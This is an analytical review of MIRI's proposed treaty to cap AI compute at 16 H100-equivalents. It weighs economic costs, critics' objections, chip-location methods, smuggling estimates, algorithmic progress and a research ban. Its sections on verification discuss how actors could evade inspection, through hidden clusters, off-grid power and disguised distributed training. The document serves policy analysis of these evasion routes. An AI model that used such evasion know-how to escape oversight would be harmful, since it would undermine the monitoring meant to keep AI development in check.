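Collier reports that more mainstream AI safety organizations think MIRI rejects valuable work in favor of policies that nobody could implement and that would "tank the global economy" if somebody did. The MIRI employee questions how monitoring chips would do that, since people could keep using ChatGPT and finding new uses for it, and MIRI would make exceptions for medical AI. Nvidia's share price would fall, but the employee argues that missing out on future growth is different from becoming poorer.

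That is a good answer to a claim about monitoring alone. It is less convincing for the whole plan, which would cost people more than hypothetical gains. AI companies are spending money now on buildings, power lines and chips, and their suppliers would lose income if the spending stopped. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending for 2026 equal to around 0.6% of the world's annual output, although some of it would continue under MIRI's plan. A sudden cut could still cause a recession in places that depend on the industry, and a fall in technology shares would affect pensions and other investments, but this falls well short of wrecking the world economy.

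The Listener doubts, on political grounds, that anyone will give up so much shareholder value, even if human survival is at stake. Nvidia is the world's most valuable company, and the other technology giants have invested heavily in AI. MIRI has no real rebuttal to this prediction. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for an agreement doesn't exist yet, and they offer their draft partly as a direction for research.

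### Whether the evidence supports so strict a limit

Transformer's review finds the book's measures understandable given what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. If the first superintelligence might arrive without a smaller disaster to warn people, stopping now may be sensible. But the review says they barely explain why governments should choose these measures or why other proposals would fail. The November agreement gives some of the missing explanation by comparing the cap with training thresholds and the difficulty of finding small clusters.

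Frontier training runs used tens of thousands of GPUs when Collier wrote. She argues that so low a limit makes sense only if one expects a single AI to improve rapidly from below human ability to far above it, with no other systems able to keep it in check. One must also expect it to improve its own code so much that the amount of hardware hardly matters. If progress is more gradual, she says, developers can learn from failures in weaker systems, and governments have more time to respond. The MIRI employee denies that the case depends on any of this, saying that an AI could be impossible to control even after slow progress and that several could become dangerous at about the same time. The employee also says that nobody at MIRI seriously claims hardware will be irrelevant. Collier answered some of these points but didn't return to the chips.

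She is right that the limit should depend on the speed of progress. If dangerous systems will need huge clusters for many years, governments could start with a much higher limit and lower it as they learn more. MIRI answers that nobody knows how long such systems will need huge clusters, and that setting the limit too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low.

This argument doesn't require MIRI's near-certainty about extinction. With eight billion people alive, a measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, which most people would consider worth some inconvenience to hobbyists. However, the argument assumes that a stricter limit makes the world safer, and a strict limit can also make an agreement less likely.

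Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty with a cap of 16 chips would cut the chance of extinction by five percentage points but has a 1% chance of adoption, while one with a cap of 1,600 would cut it by only two points but has a 10% chance. The looser treaty would do four times as much good on average. MIRI would dispute the two-point figure, since it thinks a loose treaty would hardly reduce the danger. The disagreement is partly about what governments will accept and partly about how much protection a looser cap would give. The fact that one of the two mistakes would do more harm than the other doesn't settle either question.

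William MacAskill, a philosopher who puts the risk from AI between 1% and 10%, raises a similar concern about the ban as a whole. *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes his view that a worldwide ban is extremely unlikely, could do harm if governments carried it out badly, and distracts from more practical work. Stopping the leaders, for instance, would let slower developers catch up, so more companies would be in the race if the ban ended before anyone had learned to make AI safe. He also recalls someone who could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety but dismissed the whole field as an attempt to stop AI. He guesses that Yudkowsky's Time article was a large part of the reason.

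A worldwide cap would partly solve the problem of slower developers, because it would apply to them too. It wouldn't help if important countries stayed out or the agreement collapsed early. MacAskill's point about distraction is harder to test, since the book may also have brought new people and money into the field.

He objects to the ban but not to monitoring the hardware. When the MIRI side assumed he opposed government monitoring of computing power, he replied that he definitely didn't, because having more options is generally good for society. He might therefore support a chip registry and inspections of large data centers while rejecting the ban they are supposed to enforce.

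### Research and open models

In *Looking for a ray of hope in IABIED*, a reader convinced by the book asks how anyone could learn to make AI safe without advanced chips, or how people could cautiously use them for that purpose under international monitoring. The drafts partly answer this, since researchers could study existing models on monitored hardware or on clusters below the cap, and the Technical Body could approve larger runs for safety evaluations.

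But MIRI also fears what such studies might reveal. Yudkowsky and Soares warn on the book's website that people who examined the inner workings of existing models could learn something about intelligence and use it to invent more efficient algorithms, which might escape monitoring. Interpretability researchers try to explain these inner workings, and according to *Contra Collier on IABIED* the book calls them heroes. An international body would have to decide which of their findings they could publish. The harm to research would therefore come less from the 16-chip cap than from the rules on what people may study and share.

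The limits would do more harm to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These models let people run an AI on their own machines without a company's permission or monitoring, and they make it harder for a government to censor AI by pressuring a few firms. MIRI's thresholds would stop developers from training new open-weight models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and restrict further training of existing ones. Plan A would also end the training of new open-weight models after 2030, although nobody would search private computers for old ones.

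Alexander accepts that banning open models would be a real loss of freedom. He suggests that companies may stop giving models away anyway, since the latest open models cost more than $100 million to train and 2030's might cost $10 billion. Plan A would try to replace open weights with open research by making companies publish their methods, so that any firm with similar computing power could build a comparable model. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Alexander is less optimistic, because a government might adopt the ban on open models and ignore the duty to publish.

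MIRI can't offer even this compensation, because a duty to publish better training methods would defeat its aim of keeping them from spreading. People who value open models mainly as a protection against concentrated power would have to rely instead on shared control of the treaty's institutions, which under the November agreement would answer mainly to the US and Chinese governments.

### ControlAI and the case against banning data centers

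Some critics of hardware limits agree with MIRI that nobody should build superintelligence. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants superintelligence prohibited worldwide but opposes a ban on new data centers in the United States. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that if companies couldn't build more data centers there, they would spend the money on better algorithms, use their existing data centers or build in countries such as the United Arab Emirates. They also argue that Chinese companies would carry on as before.

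To show how much algorithms matter, they cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that training the early language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000, while training an equivalent model now costs $73. At $2 an hour, $73 pays for about 36 hours on one H100, so a cluster at MIRI's cap could train it in a little over two hours. GPT-2 is harmless by today's standards, but the example shows how a fixed amount of hardware becomes more useful over time. Some of the nearly 600-fold saving comes from better and cheaper chips, so it overstates the effect of algorithms.

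Leahy and Alfour also consider it unilateral disarmament for one country alone to ban the "precursors" of superintelligence, such as computing power and current AI systems, which have military, scientific and commercial uses. That country would be weaker and would have to hope that its rivals followed. They would like every country to ban superintelligence itself, even if others don't. For the precursors, they prefer agreements that take effect only when enough countries have joined, with inspections and penalties such as export controls on countries that build data centers above a certain size.

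Leahy and Alfour's position is therefore much closer to MIRI's than the slogan of prohibiting superintelligence instead of data centers suggests. Both want an international ban and monitoring of computing power, and neither wants one country to act on trust alone. MIRI doesn't propose to ban data centers either. The main difference is that MIRI specifies a chip limit and a procedure for moving chips, while Leahy and Alfour leave the limits open. That makes their proposal easier to support, but it postpones the arguments about gaming cards, university labs and inspectors that any agreement would have to settle.

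A government can impose a moratorium on new data centers without a treaty, and large building sites are easy to see. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, arguing that democracy needed time to catch up with AI. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so a halt there could slow the growth of the world's stock and leave future inspectors with fewer chips to find, as long as the chips didn't go elsewhere.

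They probably would, at least in part, and some might go to countries where inspectors would have more trouble reaching them. A moratorium would also let existing data centers train new models, which MIRI's plan would forbid. It could even hinder that plan, because some countries might have to build new facilities for the small clusters that have to move.

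## Whether the existing chips can be found

A limit on chips restrains only the owners whom governments can find. Under MIRI's agreement, each government would search its own territory, and the others would check that it hadn't missed or hidden anything. A government looking for a startup's servers at home can demand sales records and send police to a warehouse. American officials who suspected a secret Chinese state project couldn't do either in China, nor could Chinese officials in the United States.

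Scher and colleagues outline plans for both searches in their appendix on locating chips. They would begin with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to see and could finish a prohibited training run soonest.

| Clusters above | Deadline for registering them | Time a cluster of this size needs to reach the Strict Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
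| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The times in the last column assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed. For clusters just above each limit, they nearly match the deadlines, so someone who started a secret run on the day the agreement took effect would lose the cluster at about the time the run finished. But a cluster of 99 H100s, well above its limit, could stay unregistered for two years, long enough to reach the threshold six times.

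Governments would already have been monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement began, which makes the first deadline more plausible. On day 1, domestic officials and foreign inspectors would go to the major data centers to stop anyone from removing chips. By day 10, investigators would have worked through server makers' records and interviewed people who build and maintain data centers. They would turn to AI startups and research organizations by day 100. For the rest of the two years, domestic authorities would look for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, while foreign governments concentrated on possible secret state projects.

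### The conflict with the 120-day deadline

Article V allows only 120 days for the whole job, so a government that followed the appendix exactly could be in breach for about 20 months.

The two timetables would be consistent if owners had to report within 120 days and governments had two years to find those who didn't. Scher and colleagues may mean something like this, since they expect owners to have reported every covered cluster by day 100. But Article V makes the government responsible for finding the clusters and, read literally, doesn't excuse a government that misses some despite an honest effort. A rival country could therefore treat a few overlooked university servers as evidence of cheating.

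In their notes on Article V, Scher and colleagues consider separate deadlines for clusters of different sizes, but worry that these would give governments more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centers. Even so, a deadline that every large country would probably miss seems worse, because nobody could tell cheating from a slow search.

### Which methods work at each size

Scher and colleagues expect domestic searches to depend heavily on reports and sales records. Owners would declare their clusters, and investigators would compare the declarations with several years of sales by chipmakers and server companies. They rate mandatory reporting as very useful for clusters of every size, but sales records as only somewhat useful in domestic searches for clusters of 100 or fewer chips. Resale is a likely reason, since a single server may have passed through a bankrupt startup, a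 broker and a repair shop, while a company that bought 5,000 chips has few places to put them. For small holdings, they rely more on offers to buy or store the chips, and on sting operations against black-market dealers.

Satellites are most useful for checking on other governments. From above, a data center differs from other buildings mainly in its cooling equipment. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) worked out how this difference fades as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s produces about 10 megawatts of heat and needs large cooling towers or chiller plants. It stands out because the building may cover only about 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container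 with ordinary air conditioning.

Koopmanschap and Barten also report a test of a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may have much better methods, but the result is what one would expect from the cooling equipment.

Satellites' ability to detect a site depends on the heat it gives off, so more efficient chips allow a site to have more computing power before it can be detected. A site with B200s equal in computing power to 16,000 H100s would be about as hard to see as one with 10,000 H100s, because B200s are more efficient.

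Electricity use also becomes less informative as sites get smaller. Scher and colleagues would investigate every site with unusually high consumption, including aluminum smelters and desalination plants, in case somebody had converted one into a secret data center. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has roughly 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, so inspectors could plausibly visit them all. They would also have to rule out cryptocurrency mines, factories and other steady users of that much power. But a hundred H100s use only about 100 kilowatts, and the United States has millions of commercial customers of roughly that size.

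A government could also power hidden chips without using the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. Underwater data centers have also been suggested as a hiding place, though *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether they could feasibly be used to train frontier models. Hiding chips inside a declared data center might be simpler, because it already has power and cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the designs of such buildings for hidden rooms, a practice borrowed from nuclear inspections.

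Whistleblowers can reveal what instruments miss. Scher and colleagues consider them very useful for checking on other governments, whatever the size of the cluster. The agreement they propose would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, void any contract that forbade them to speak, and offer them and their families asylum. These measures should help most against large projects, which need builders, electricians, technicians and researchers. A container of a hundred chips might need only two or three people, whom the owner could choose carefully.

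Inspectors would then visit the suspected site. Domestic authorities could search as many buildings as their laws and budgets allowed. Foreign inspectors could make at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the United States and China agreed to change the number. Once they had approved an inspection, the host would have to admit the team within 24 hours. Inspecting 1,000 suspect buildings in one country would take 50 years at that rate, so foreign governments would need strong evidence about a building before asking to see it.

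### Why most chips might be registered early

Scher and colleagues claim that governments would register most of the world's AI chips quickly but take much longer to register most of the clusters. This is possible because one data center with 100,000 chips has as many chips as a thousand clusters of 100.

To estimate the proportions, they assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, a curve that people also use for wealth, where a few very large cases account for much of the total. The number of clusters larger than a given size *s* is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ *s*^α, and the exponent α determines how quickly clusters become rarer as they get bigger. If the smallest cluster has size *L* and the largest has size *H*, then for any α other than 1:

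share of chips in clusters larger than *s* = (*H*^(1−α) − *s*^(1−α)) ÷ (*H*^(1−α) − *L*^(1−α))

The result depends heavily on α. In an illustrative example, clusters range from 16 to 200,000 H100-equivalents. If α is 0.5, clusters above 10,000 make up 3% of all clusters and hold 78% of the computing power, while those below 100 hold 1.4%. If α is 0.9, clusters above 10,000 hold only 42%, and those below 100 hold 13%. With a world stock of 30 million H100-equivalents, clusters below 100 would hold about 400,000 if α is 0.5 and nearly 4 million if it is 0.9.

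Scher and colleagues fitted their curve to the dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiles public information on about 500 machines. The dataset includes a machine only if, when it started up, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. By March 2025, that meant about 2,000 H100-equivalents. The dataset has some smaller machines from earlier years, when the leader was slower, but it leaves out new clusters of 16 or 100 H100-equivalents. To cover clusters of 16, Scher and colleagues extend the curve to less than a hundredth of the size of the newest machines in the data.

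The data also cover only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. The gaps could bias the curve in either direction. Companies often publicize only their largest machines, so small ones are probably underrepresented. But Pilz and colleagues found less than 4% of Google's TPUs, which Google presumably keeps mostly in large data centers.

Figures on ownership better support MIRI's main claim. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI computing power, and Pilz and colleagues expect that such companies usually put thousands of chips in the same data center. Reports from these five companies could therefore account for most of the world's AI computing power within days. Nobody seems to have counted the chips in clusters of 16 to 100, which MIRI expects to take longest to find.

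### What public researchers have found

Epoch AI has been mapping large data centers from satellite images, building permits and company documents. It started with 13 American sites, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026, the map covered 86 sites, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to its *AI data centers*. On December 3, Epoch AI put the share at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

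Epoch AI, a research group without search warrants or spy satellites, has probably located nearly half of the world's AI computing power. This is good evidence for MIRI's view that the largest data centers are hard to hide, but weak evidence about smaller ones, because the average site on Epoch's map holds something like 150,000 H100-equivalents. Even large sites can escape notice for a while. While looking for Meta's Prometheus data center, Epoch's researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites that were missing from their map.

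Most of the mapped sites are in the United States, and there is much less public information about many other countries. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) lists Australia, Italy and South Korea among the American allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. These countries may have few chips, but a public map can't rule out unreported ones.

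Researchers know more about who owns the chips than about where they are. Using Epoch AI's figures, Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents have a known corporate owner. They attribute another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. They think researchers could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

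In a domestic search, knowing who owns the chips is almost as useful as knowing where they are, since the government can order the owner to disclose their location. Foreign inspectors would still have to find the building or trust what the company told them.

### Chips smuggled into China

Sales records are least reliable for illegally obtained chips. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Independent estimates are similar.

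Between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips may have reached China illegally in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025). In their working paper for CNAS (2025), Grunewald and Fist describe a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The stock sellers claimed to have implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

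Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Indictments and investigative reporting alone provide evidence of nearly 300,000. MIRI's lower figure therefore looks too low, and its upper figure may be too, although MIRI counted H100s rather than H100-equivalents and wrote slightly earlier.

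Trade statistics also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the price MIRI gives for H100s, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 of them. Some of the servers may have been ordinary ones without AI chips, so the difference is better evidence of large-scale smuggling than of the number of chips smuggled.

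Many smuggled chips may be in commercial data centers that Chinese officials could find easily. But the owners would have reason not to declare the chips if doing so might expose them or their suppliers to American penalties. The agreement might need an amnesty, which the drafts don't mention.

The larger difficulty is that Washington couldn't check China's declaration against Nvidia's sales. If China declared 500,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's range implies that the list could exceed the true total or leave out 1.1 million. American intelligence may have a better estimate, as ChinaTalk hopes, but Chinese officials would then have to persuade Washington that any chips in that estimate but not on their list didn't exist.

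### If 1% of the chips went missing

Suppose the world has 30 million H100-equivalents and the search misses 1% of them, or 300,000. If someone joined them all into one cluster, under MIRI's assumptions each would do about 9.9 × 10^14 useful operations per second:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (300,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s) ≈ 3,400 seconds

The cluster would reach the Strict Threshold in about 56 minutes.

A single cluster that large would need at least 300 megawatts if it used H100s, so it would be very hard to hide. But the owners could split the 300,000 chips into 30 clusters of 10,000, each able to reach the threshold in 1.2 days, or 300 clusters of 1,000, each able to reach it in 12 days. If they split the chips into 18,750 clusters of 16, each would need two years to reach it alone.

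The percentage of chips found is a poor measure of success. Three hidden clusters of 1,000 chips each would be only 0.01% of the world's total, but they could be more dangerous than 1% hidden in clusters of 16.

Hidden chips would gradually lose their value if inspectors tracked new ones. MIRI makes this argument about countries outside the agreement, whose chips would break down or become obsolete without replacements. It also applies to secret clusters, but their chips might last several years, and a cluster of 1,000 needs less than two weeks.

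### What would settle the disagreement

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the part of such an agreement most likely to fail as the limit falls. They expect governments to find most data centers of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tries to hide them, but don't think governments could rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 comes from a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies might do better.

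Scher and colleagues also expect the search to become much harder below 10,000 chips. They conclude that governments should start with the large sites, combine many methods and act before the chips spread further.

The two groups differ partly because Koopmanschap and Barten focus on what an outsider could detect, whereas Scher and colleagues also rely on the legal powers of a government that wants to comply. MIRI's plan is fairly convincing for companies and universities under such a government, since most would probably report their chips when the law required it, but it is much less convincing against a government that is hiding its own project.

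Governments could work out how many chips were missing by comparing the serial numbers of all the chips manufacturers had sold with those inspectors had seen. This would not show whether the missing chips were in one building or thousands. Governments would also need to know how often searchers find a cluster of a given size when its owner is trying to hide it.

The United States and China could run a blind test in which each hides clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents on its own territory and the other looks for them. Using electric heaters to imitate much of the chips' power use and heat would make the test cheaper, but it would then not show whether sales records could help searchers find chips. If searchers found all of 59 randomly placed clusters of one size, they could be 95% confident of finding at least 95% of others hidden in the same way. The result for clusters of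 1,000 would be the most informative, because satellites seem unable to detect clusters of that size and MIRI is unsure whether governments could find them.

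## Whether a cap of 16 H100-equivalents would prevent dangerous training

Even if governments found every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, people could still train models on smaller ones. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, the training limits work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and any model that people can train below the limits is harmless. Both conditions depend on how capable a model developers can train with a given amount of computing, and that capability keeps rising.

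### What 16 chips can do

MIRI starts from the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, and assumes that a training run achieves half of it:

16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

10^22 FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

Eight H100s, the limit suggested in the book, would take about 15 days to reach the Monitored Threshold and four years to reach the Strict Threshold, twice as long as 16 H100s would.

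Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. Training would take twice as long in 16-bit arithmetic, but it could take less time in 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips run about twice as fast as 8-bit. A Blackwell cluster just below the cap might therefore reach 10^24 operations in a year if developers could train well with 4-bit numbers.

### What models near the thresholds can do

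As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, a token being a word or part of one. By this rule, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a model with a billion weights on 1.7 trillion tokens. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. It wrote fluent paragraphs but often got facts wrong. Scher and colleagues say that models of this size have so far appeared innocuous, but they would keep monitoring such models in case better methods changed that.

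Training OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in roughly seven months. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about the same amount, but the model does much better on a broad test of knowledge, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Some of that improvement may come from larger models, if OpenAI used their output to train gpt-oss-20b.

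According to MIRI, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Less than two years later, DeepSeek-R1 outperformed it with an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten widely used tests. That December, a commenter on a forum post about these trends forecast that a model trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP would reach 65 by September 29, 2026, with an 80% range of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. If the forecast was right, someone with 16 H100s and the best methods could now train a similar model in about seven months, or in six weeks at the low end of the range.

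That would be impressive but not obviously dangerous, since anyone can already download DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. For now, an unmonitored owner would probably get a more capable model by downloading one than by training one from scratch, but MIRI worries about how long this will last.

### How fast training is getting cheaper

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean the yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. The term is slightly misleading, because the savings come from better training data as well as better algorithms.

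Scher and colleagues' figure of threefold a year comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists two similar estimates: a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a study's figure of about threefold for open models. But the 2024 study covered only pre-training, and two analyses from December 2025 suggest that recent progress has been faster.

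Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 179 models' scores on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They then separated the effect of more computing from the effect of better methods:

ability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here *k* is how much ability rises with computing, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of

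e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very sensitive to *k*. The first two Llama families give factors of five and four, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from one (no progress) to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, they got a factor of nine, with a range of three to 40.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it tracks over time the least compute any model had needed to reach that score, and fits a line to those records. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines falls about 60-fold. This analysis includes post-training, which the threefold figure leaves out.

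The individual lines range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and some rest on only two models. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, had made progress look faster than it was. Without them the average fell to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim but still doubted the method. Developers may also have tuned newer models to the tests, and reasoning models do more of their computing after training, which this method doesn't count. The post forecasts about 20-fold progress over the next year, with an 80% range of twofold to 200-fold.

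Epoch AI reviewed published estimates of the rate and found error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The best guess in its newsletter is tenfold, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. Threefold therefore looks too low as a central estimate, but nobody has measured the rate with any precision.

The two December analyses also measure different things. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output. MIRI measured how little compute followers need to catch up with a leader, including when they copy its ideas or train on its output. Under MIRI's agreement the leaders would have to stop, so followers could catch up only with models that already existed. To go further, they would have to make their own discoveries, probably more slowly. The estimates of 16-fold and 60-fold therefore seem more relevant to reproducing today's models than to training more dangerous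 ones.

### How long the cap would work

If the rate stays constant, a smaller training run matches an older, larger one after

years = ln(larger FLOP ÷ smaller FLOP) ÷ ln(yearly fall)

A year of training on 16 H100s comes to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Source of the rate | Years until 10^22 FLOP does what 10^24 does today | Years after Grok 4's release until a one-year run on 16 H100s could match it |
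|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 20-fold | MIRI post, author's expectation | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 60-fold | MIRI post, weighted average | 1.1 | 1.7 |

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so at tenfold progress the owner of an unmonitored cluster could start a comparable run in mid-2028. Grok 4 didn't cause a catastrophe, so dangerous training presumably needs more computing than that, but nobody knows how much more.

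The delay could also be shorter than the two years that 16 H100s need to reach the Strict Threshold, because an owner could wait for better methods before starting. If methods improved threefold a year, the best plan would be to wait about nine months and then train for 11, matching today's 10^24 FLOP run in 20 months. With tenfold improvement, it would take 13 months, including the wait.

A cap may slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In its experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Developers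 were increasing their computing about fourfold a year during this period, so some of the apparently steady progress may have come from using the same inventions on larger runs.

If that is right, people confined to 16 chips would gain less from new methods than the table implies. Epoch AI takes the argument seriously but notes that it extrapolates from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP to runs 100,000 times as large. Epoch also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in the computing used to train them, probably because of better data. A cap on chips would do little to stop people from collecting better data.

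### Why MIRI adds a research ban

Scher and colleagues don't expect the cap to work for long by itself. If governments limited only computing, AI methods could keep improving until ordinary home computers were enough for dangerous AI. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress at the rate of threefold a year. Another such jump could make the limits too high with little warning. They also worry about approaches other than today's neural networks, which might need far less computing. People learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests to them that far more efficient methods exist.

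Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Nobody could lawfully fund, teach or publish research that the Technical Body banned. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, would stay legal. Barnett thinks governments would need some such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

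The Technical Body could also lower the cap to eight H100-equivalents, but if training methods became ten times more efficient each year, halving the cap would offset less than four months of progress.

A ban would have to be very effective to replace repeated cuts to the cap. Grok 4's training run used a thousand times as much computing as 16 H100s could supply in a year. If progress cuts the computing needed tenfold each year, that gap closes in three years. A ban that slowed progress to about 3.2-fold a year would extend that to six. Scher and colleagues say the halt might have to last decades. For the gap to last 20 years, the ban would have to hold progress to about 1.4-fold a year, so that the computing needed halved only every two years.

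### Whether anyone could check the ban

Inspectors can check the cap by counting chips, but the cap would then depend on a ban that is much harder to check. The largest experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used about 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 can do in 17 minutes under MIRI's assumptions. Inspectors could not detect work like that by counting chips, however low the cap.

The chip rules would still help, because results from small experiments often fail to hold at larger scales, and tests above 10^22 FLOP would need approval. The Technical Body would also evaluate models trained between the two thresholds, partly to learn how much methods had improved despite the ban. But it would miss any discovery that people kept out of declared runs.

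To enforce the ban, each country would have an agency to stay in contact with researchers and penalize violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors in some former AI research organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Barnett adds that a government would find it hard to recruit leading researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing.

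That number may be too low if better data accounts for much of the progress, as Epoch AI believes. Many people who select, write or check training examples don't think of themselves as AI researchers, and their industry is large. Surge AI, which supplies such data, reportedly had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2025.

Barnett also sees several ways the ban could fail. Researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and governments could refuse inspectors access to classified programs. Even a government with no secret program would have trouble proving that it had none. If AI systems learned to do the research themselves, interviewing human researchers would accomplish much less.

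The precedents are mixed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made some information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it. In 1979 the American government went to court to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues also cite American export controls on encryption, which the government treated as a weapon until 1996. Strong encryption software spread abroad in the early 1990s anyway, which suggests that better training methods may also be hard to contain.

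### Training spread over many small sites

A group could try to get around the cap by training one model on many small clusters in different places. The agreement covers this, because it counts chips networked for one job as a single cluster, but such runs might be hard to detect.

Splitting a training run across clusters of 16 H100s is a much greater threat to MIRI's low limit, the Strict Threshold, than to a limit set at the size of the largest runs. Two such clusters could reach the Strict Threshold in a year. Matching Grok 4's training in the same time would take about 1,000 clusters, even if the slow connections between them didn't reduce efficiency, and would cost around $500 million at 2025 prices. Hobbyists couldn't afford that, and a government that could might prefer one well-hidden site.

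Slow connections make training less efficient, though researchers are finding ways to reduce the loss. Barnett notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods, and that governments would find this progress difficult to undo.

Detection is the weak point because each site might look like a small, legal cluster. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but he concedes that capable adversaries might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could look for the organizers instead. Governments could also limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the cap, though a lower cap would require a more intrusive search.

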